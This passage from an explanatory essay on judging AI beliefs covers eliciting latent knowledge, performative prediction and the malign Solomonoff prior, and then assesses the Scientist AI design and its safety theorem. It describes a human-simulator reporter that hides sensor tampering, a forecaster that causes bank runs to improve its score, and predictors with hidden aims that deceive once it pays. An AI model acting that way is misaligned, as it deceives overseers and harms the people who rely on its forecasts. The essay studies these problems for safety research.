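Another defence keeps the form of Quine's argument but appeals to what deliberation requires rather than what science requires. David Enoch argues that nobody can seriously deliberate about what to do without assuming that some answers are better than others, so we are justified in believing in moral and other normative truths. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, objects that the two cases differ. People justify belief in electrons by inferring that the best explanation is true, and they have to make such inferences whenever they explain anything. Someone deciding whether to send out a tired driver has to weigh reasons, but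 can do so without inferring that moral truths exist from the fact that deliberation assumes them. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to repair the argument by starting from what successful inquiry requires.

Even if one of these arguments works, it shows only that there are some truths about what we ought to do. It doesn't help a filter choose between two moral claims.

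### When nobody ever sees the result

Claims about long-run consequences are plainly factual, but the evidence for them comes too late. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jesse Clifton and a co-author consider several things "good performance" could mean and argue that it gives very little guidance in such cases.

It could mean avoiding guaranteed losses, like those of the system that paid £1.20 for tickets worth £1. But a system can avoid them with almost any starting probabilities, so this doesn't narrow down what to believe about the next 200 years. It could also mean doing well in the long run, as Hedge and logical induction are guaranteed to do. Those guarantees assume that the system sees its results and can keep trying, but nobody can build the tunnel a thousand times, and some mistakes are permanent.

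It could also mean using whatever has worked before. Clifton and a co-author reply that a track record is useful only if whatever caused the past successes is also at work in the new problem. Gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters but a bad guide to share prices, and we can say roughly why. If somebody defends that explanation by citing its own track record, the same question applies to that record. Eventually the justification has to rest on principles that aren't based on performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

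Where such principles don't settle a question, Clifton and the co-author favour suspending judgment. One way to do this is to give a range of probabilities. Suppose the firm puts the claim about the tunnel between 0.3 and 0.7, and supporting the tunnel would do £1 million of good if the claim is true and £1 million of harm if it is false. The expected result is anywhere from a £400,000 loss to a £400,000 gain, so the firm can't tell from the range whether to support the tunnel. Clifton and the co-author accept that their view may leave people clueless about how to improve the far future.

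Their argument is strong for results that nobody will ever see, but many long-run claims have earlier consequences. If the bridge's bearings will fail in 30 years, they should already be wearing at a measurable rate. The firm can test that now, although predicting failure from that wear still depends on a theory of how bearings break.

### Confidence where there is no feedback

Excellent engineers and founders can hold confident, mistaken views on subjects where being wrong has no consequences for them. An AI system could have the same pattern, and a filter might hide it. Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to all its answers, and is right 90% of the time on questions the firm can check but 60% of the time on questions nobody can check. Its measured calibration is perfect, but its average Brier score on the uncheckable questions is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always assigning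 50%.

The model that Igoe and colleagues trained couldn't tell true hypotheses from false ones in a subject it hadn't trained on, which gives some reason to worry about questions that nobody can check. The firm can estimate how unreliable the system is on such questions by withholding some feedback. It could filter the system using only questions that resolve within a month, then test it on questions that take a year, or on a subject it left out. If accuracy falls as the test questions differ more from those used for filtering, while confidence stays the same, the system should state less confidence on the questions that nobody can check. How much less is a matter of judgement, because the trend may not continue for those questions.

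### What to do with an untestable belief

The firm has four options for a belief that it can't test.

| Option | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Exact duplicates | A test may become possible later, as it did for the Moon |
| Quarantine it: store it, but let it guide nothing | Claims that connect to nothing else, such as the Absolute | The system acts as if the claim didn't matter |
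| Keep it at its prior probability | The galaxy, one-off events, some long-run claims | The number may only reflect how often people repeat the claim |
| Judge it by another standard | Mathematics, definitions, moral claims | Someone has to choose the standard and apply it honestly |

Quarantining a belief can be reckless, even though it looks cautious. If the firm quarantines "heavy trucks may crack the bridge within 50 years" because it can't test the claim in time, it will route trucks as if the risk were zero. A belief that could affect a serious decision should therefore keep a probability, or a range of them. The firm should record that this estimate has never been tested, so that nobody mistakes it for one that has held up over 400 departures.

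The firm can ask for a proof of a mathematical claim, and can judge a definition by whether people find it convenient and apply it consistently. Moral claims need argument, and people who will take responsibility for the decision. The system can help by forecasting the results of each option, but its record of predicting late trucks doesn't qualify it to decide how tired a driver can be and still be allowed to drive.

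## When the score rewards copying people or changing the outcome

Even when the firm can test a claim, the system can score well without holding true beliefs. It can predict what people will say if they supply the answers, or make its forecasts come true if people act on them. Some researchers also worry that the best available predictor could contain something with its own aims, which would predict accurately until inaccurate predictions served those aims better.

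### Saying what people would say

Suppose the delivery firm wants the system to judge whether a load of vaccines is still usable on arrival. Staff produce the training answers by reading the temperature logger in the truck and marking the load as good if the reading never went above 8 °C. The system also sees the weather and the cooling unit's power use. One hot day the cooling unit fails and the logger sticks at 5 °C. The system has enough information to work out that the vaccines have spoiled, but staff would mark the load as good. Nothing in the training determines whether the system will report that the vaccines have spoiled or give the answer staff would give.

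Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the general problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for the sequence whose forecast video people like best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor must represent this tampering somewhere to forecast the resulting video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report such tampering to people.

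An obvious approach is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope it stays honest on harder ones. But two very different reporters could pass this training:

- A *direct translator* finds out what the predictor has concluded and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in the room, the translator looks for the diamond among those points.
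- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

An honest reporter and one that copies people's judgments give the same answers on simple cases, so they get the same score. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and people can't provide reliable training answers for those cases. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model that says whatever its questioner is most likely to believe, and that model also says it is honest.

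The simulator scores better than the direct translator when people make mistakes that it can predict. Suppose staff label 1,000 loads and get 20 wrong, always because frost covered part of the logger's display. The direct translator matches 980 of the labels, while a simulator that has learnt about the frost matches all 1,000. A filter that used these labels would rank a belief about what staff write above a true belief about the vaccines. The truth probes described earlier may similarly detect what most people believe instead of what is true.

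Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. Their argument therefore shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for solutions. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, though most proposals explored approaches the centre had already considered.

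More sensors would help the firm, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them. Where possible, it is better to score the system against something closer to the truth. If a laboratory tests a random sample of the vaccines, copying the staff's mistakes no longer improves the system's score on those loads. This doesn't solve the problem for questions that no laboratory can answer.

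### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose also that publishing a probability *p* makes the real chance of a run 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Only a forecast of 0.5 equals the chance it produces, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

| Announced probability | Real chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
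|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst score because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible. Announcing 0 or 1 is inaccurate, but makes the outcome much easier to predict. Since 0 and 1 score equally well, a system that only maximizes its score gains as much by causing a run as by preventing one. The log score has the same flaw, although its best forecasts are about 0.04 and 0.96 because the penalty for 0 and 1 is infinite here. Both rules are proper, but that guarantees honest reporting only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

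Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default, which makes a default more likely. They separate two properties that are the same when predictions have no influence:

- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would score better once each model's own effects are counted. In the table, these are the forecasts of 0 and 1.
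- A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself. Here, that is the forecast of 0.5.

Retraining can lead to a stable model. If the newspaper starts by announcing 0.9, runs happen 82% of the time, so the retrained model predicts 0.82. The next round gives 0.756, and each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the predictions' influence is weak enough and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved.

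If a forecast's influence on the outcome is too strong or too sudden, there may be no stable forecast. Suppose the delivery firm sends its truck early whenever the forecast probability of a late arrival is 0.5 or more, and the truck then always arrives on time. If the probability is below 0.5, the truck leaves at the normal time and is always late. No forecast is accurate, and if the firm retrains the model on the results, its forecasts will alternate between 0 and 1.

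When predictions have little influence, stable and optimal models are close together. With more influence, retraining can settle on the worst-scoring forecast, as it does for the bank. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes another such case and warns that a stable model can still perform poorly. For a belief filter, though, the accurate forecast of 0.5 is the right one despite its score. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they induce. By that standard, announcing that a bank run is certain would be a success.

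### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask when a forecaster who can influence events has reason to be honest. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards an inaccurate forecast, even when exactly one accurate forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the influence varies, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

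Weak influence is enough to cause this. Suppose drivers hurry a little less when they expect to be late, so that the chance of lateness is 0.65 + 0.1*p*. The accurate forecast is 0.722, but announcing 0.75 gets a slightly better Brier score, and the real chance is then 0.725. For a yes-or-no event, the results of Oesterheld and colleagues imply that

error of the best-scoring forecast ≤ *s* × its distance from 0.5,

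where *s* is the most that the real chance can change for each unit of change in the announcement. Here the limit is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, exactly the size of the error.

In their own version of the bank run, the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate if announced. But by their formula, announcing 1 gets the best Brier score, 0.054, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1. Announcing 1 also makes a run about 95% likely.

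For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the best forecast as close to accurate as desired, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But the rewards have to vary enormously, so a person might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. Such a rule can also give the forecaster a reason to prefer one accurate forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can achieve this accuracy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied a model that also includes audits, and constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events.

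Changing the training works better than changing the score. The trainer can hold the chances of the outcomes fixed while choosing the best forecast, then update those chances and repeat, as retraining does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this leads to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets do too when each trader has little weight. The forecast the system reaches then depends on where it started, not on which accurate forecast would score best. In their bank example, the system could still honestly forecast 0.9, with disastrous results.

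Held-out tests can miss the problem, because a forecast that came true because it was published will look like a good forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events while no efficient test can tell its forecasts from the true outcomes. The delivery firm can check for influence by keeping the forecast secret on randomly chosen days. If trucks are late more often when drivers have seen a high forecast than when it was kept secret, the firm should test its belief about rain using only the secret days.

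### Could the best predictor have aims of its own?

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every explanation anyone could write as a computer program. Each program outputs a sequence of bits and starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets about a million times the weight of a 30-bit one. The predictor discards every program that conflicts with the data so far and takes a weighted vote among the rest. This is Bayesian reweighting with starting weights that favor short programs.

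If a 1,000-bit program forecasts the data well, the total log loss of *Solomonoff induction* is at most about 1,000 bits worse than the program's, no matter how long the data continue. But program lengths depend on the programming language. No computer can carry out the full method, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever output its next bit.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, one of the three who described the SmartVault, argued in 2016 that this predictor could be dangerous. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument at length:

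1. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, produces very complex patterns from a few rules about cells on a grid.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings with aims of their own develop.
3. The beings work out that people elsewhere may use this kind of predictor for important decisions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* imagines people using one to find out what somebody would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room.
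4. At some easily described place in their universe, the beings write out the data that those people have collected. The program "run this universe and read what is written there" now fits the data perfectly.
5. They go on predicting correctly until an important decision comes up, then write whatever will make people act as the beings want.

The program that gives honest predictions also has to be long, because it must describe our universe and then locate the camera that recorded the data. Suppose the laws of either universe take 400 bits to describe and locating the camera takes another 600, so the honest program is 1,000 bits long. The beings can choose a place that takes only 100 bits to describe. If selecting this camera out of everything they might try to influence adds another 300 bits, their program is 800 bits long and gets 2^200 times the weight of the honest one. If selecting the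 camera adds 700 bits instead, their program is 1,200 bits long and the honest program gets 2^200 times the weight. The argument depends on the real lengths, which nobody knows.

Past accuracy can't show which program is in control, for the same reason that delivery records up to 2029 can't rule out a belief that changes in 2030. But the argument itself faces serious objections. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the full Solomonoff prior, so the beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. That leaves it unclear how they could search for universes in which people use it. People would have to use an approximation, and the argument would need to be made again for that case.

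In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the danger more seriously than before, though with many reservations. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Wyeth thinks this mistake could give the beings a way to manipulate its predictions.

The argument is speculative, and it poses little problem for a filter that judges short sentences like "rain delays trucks". It matters more when somebody selects whole programs or neural networks by their predictions, because one of these could have a perfect record for a reason that won't last.

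### The Scientist AI design

The fullest current attempt to build a predictor without these problems comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a system whose predictor is meant to have no preference about what happens.

Scientist AI's training data would separate what people claimed from what is known to be true. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as a claim, with its source and date. "Fridays are unlucky" would become "a driver wrote in the logbook on 3 March that Fridays are unlucky", which is true whether or not Fridays are unlucky. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the internet filling up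 with pages that say the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who make it. Unlike Musk's plan for Grok, which required a verdict on each claim before training, this approach lets the system leave the question open and weigh the evidence.

The predictor then estimates the probability that a claim is true, given all these records. A second component, the Explainer, proposes reasons why each person said what they did. For the driver's note, it must include the possibility that Fridays really are unlucky, but it also proposes superstition. Suppose drivers would write such a note with probability 0.5 if Fridays were unlucky and 0.4 if they weren't. The note then raises the probability that Fridays are unlucky only from 0.1 to about 0.12. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability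 an ideal reasoner would reach from the starting probabilities and the data.

Training must also not depend on the consequences of the predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nobody may reward it, or choose between versions of it, because of what happened after people used its answers. Later events can enter a new dataset for a future round of training, but only as ordinary records. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as causing them gives it no advantage in training.

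Separate code decides which answers to release. For the bank, it would use the predictor to estimate the probability of a run after each possible announcement, then look for an announcement that matches the estimate it produces. If several match, the code chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the least harmful. In the example with three accurate forecasts, it could pick 0.1. If none match, it can choose the announcement closest to its estimate.

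A guardrail then compares the risk of answering with the risk of saying nothing. Suppose a run has a 10% chance if the newspaper publishes no forecast. Publishing a forecast of 0.5 would raise the odds of a run ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. If the guardrail's designers allowed, say, only a doubling of the odds, it would withhold the forecast.

### What the safety theorem assumes

An imperfect predictor could still get past the guardrail by underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem says that, at every step of training,

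probability of having a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Predictors with random starting settings are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

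The inequality itself needs only a finite *C*, and training that never reaches a kind of predictor that was impossible at the start. For the result to be reassuring, several further things have to be true:

- Dangerous predictors are very rare in every group, so *R* is small.
- Training doesn't favour the dangerous ones by accident, so *C* is small too. Bengio and colleagues expect this because training gets no signal about consequences.
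- The starting probabilities and the data are neutral, and nobody has chosen them to bring about some result.
- The ideal predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail. This doesn't follow from checking each answer, because many small acceptable risks could add up.

The case for a small *R* is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, a predictor checks a mental health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). But mistakes in a real network are unlikely to be independent, because a single false belief, such as that gradual persuasion never hurts anyone, could cause all of them. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't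 assume independence. Without independence, though, the example gives no reason to expect such a tiny *R*.

They also acknowledge that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that *R* is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

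### What is missing

The largest gap is that Bengio and colleagues give no finished algorithm for separating claims from facts, only a statement of what that step must achieve. The rest of the design depends on this step, because a false claim recorded as a fact becomes part of the evidence for judging everything else. The accuracy claims apply in the limit of unlimited data and computing, and Bengio and colleagues haven't yet tested whether current training methods can meet their requirements. The design also calls for training a predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model.

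Audience members raised related concerns at Bengio's (2025) talk on an earlier version of this work, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. One asked how the system could resist attackers who plant false data once they know how it labels facts. Bengio replied that it would label a statement as fact only when it was sure, and otherwise record who said it. This protects against an ordinary false web page but not against an attack on the labelling process, a problem the 2026 paper leaves to future work. Another asked how a system that predicts harm would know what people value. Bengio answered that people should decide what counts as harm, ideally through democracy.

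### Which of the three problems it addresses

Scientist AI deals most directly with forecasts that change their own outcomes. Its training does not reward it for causing a bank run, and the code that releases answers searches for accurate announcements. The remaining difficulty is practical, because the predictor has to predict how people would react to announcements that nobody has made. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem.

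Asking whether a claim is true, instead of what somebody would say about it, only partly solves the problem of copying people, because the system might learn the wrong meaning of "true". People or their tools could verify every fact in its training data, so "what careful people would conclude" might fit those facts just as well. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would fail to explain so many different measurements, translations and claims at once. That should expose an eccentric meaning, but a misconception that most people share could also explain many claims. In the talk, Bengio said the work is "not actually solving the ELK challenge" and that he couldn't completely rule out that meanings would drift. He expects that, with enough data and computing, the system might withhold what it knows but could be trusted when it is confident.

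The design is weakest against predictors with hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving higher starting probabilities to models with short descriptions, as Solomonoff induction does. They point out that an ideal reasoner can consider models of malicious agents without becoming one. If such a model dominated, they expect that people could discover it by asking for explanations, and that the guardrail would respond to the high probability of harm.

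In Christiano's scenario, however, the beings control what their program predicts, including its forecasts of harm, so they could make a dangerous action look safe. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its test for whether a predictor is dangerous depends on the ideal posterior's own probabilities. If the beings had corrupted those probabilities, a predictor that matched them perfectly would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues rely on neutral starting probabilities to prevent this, but they assume that neutrality without proving it.
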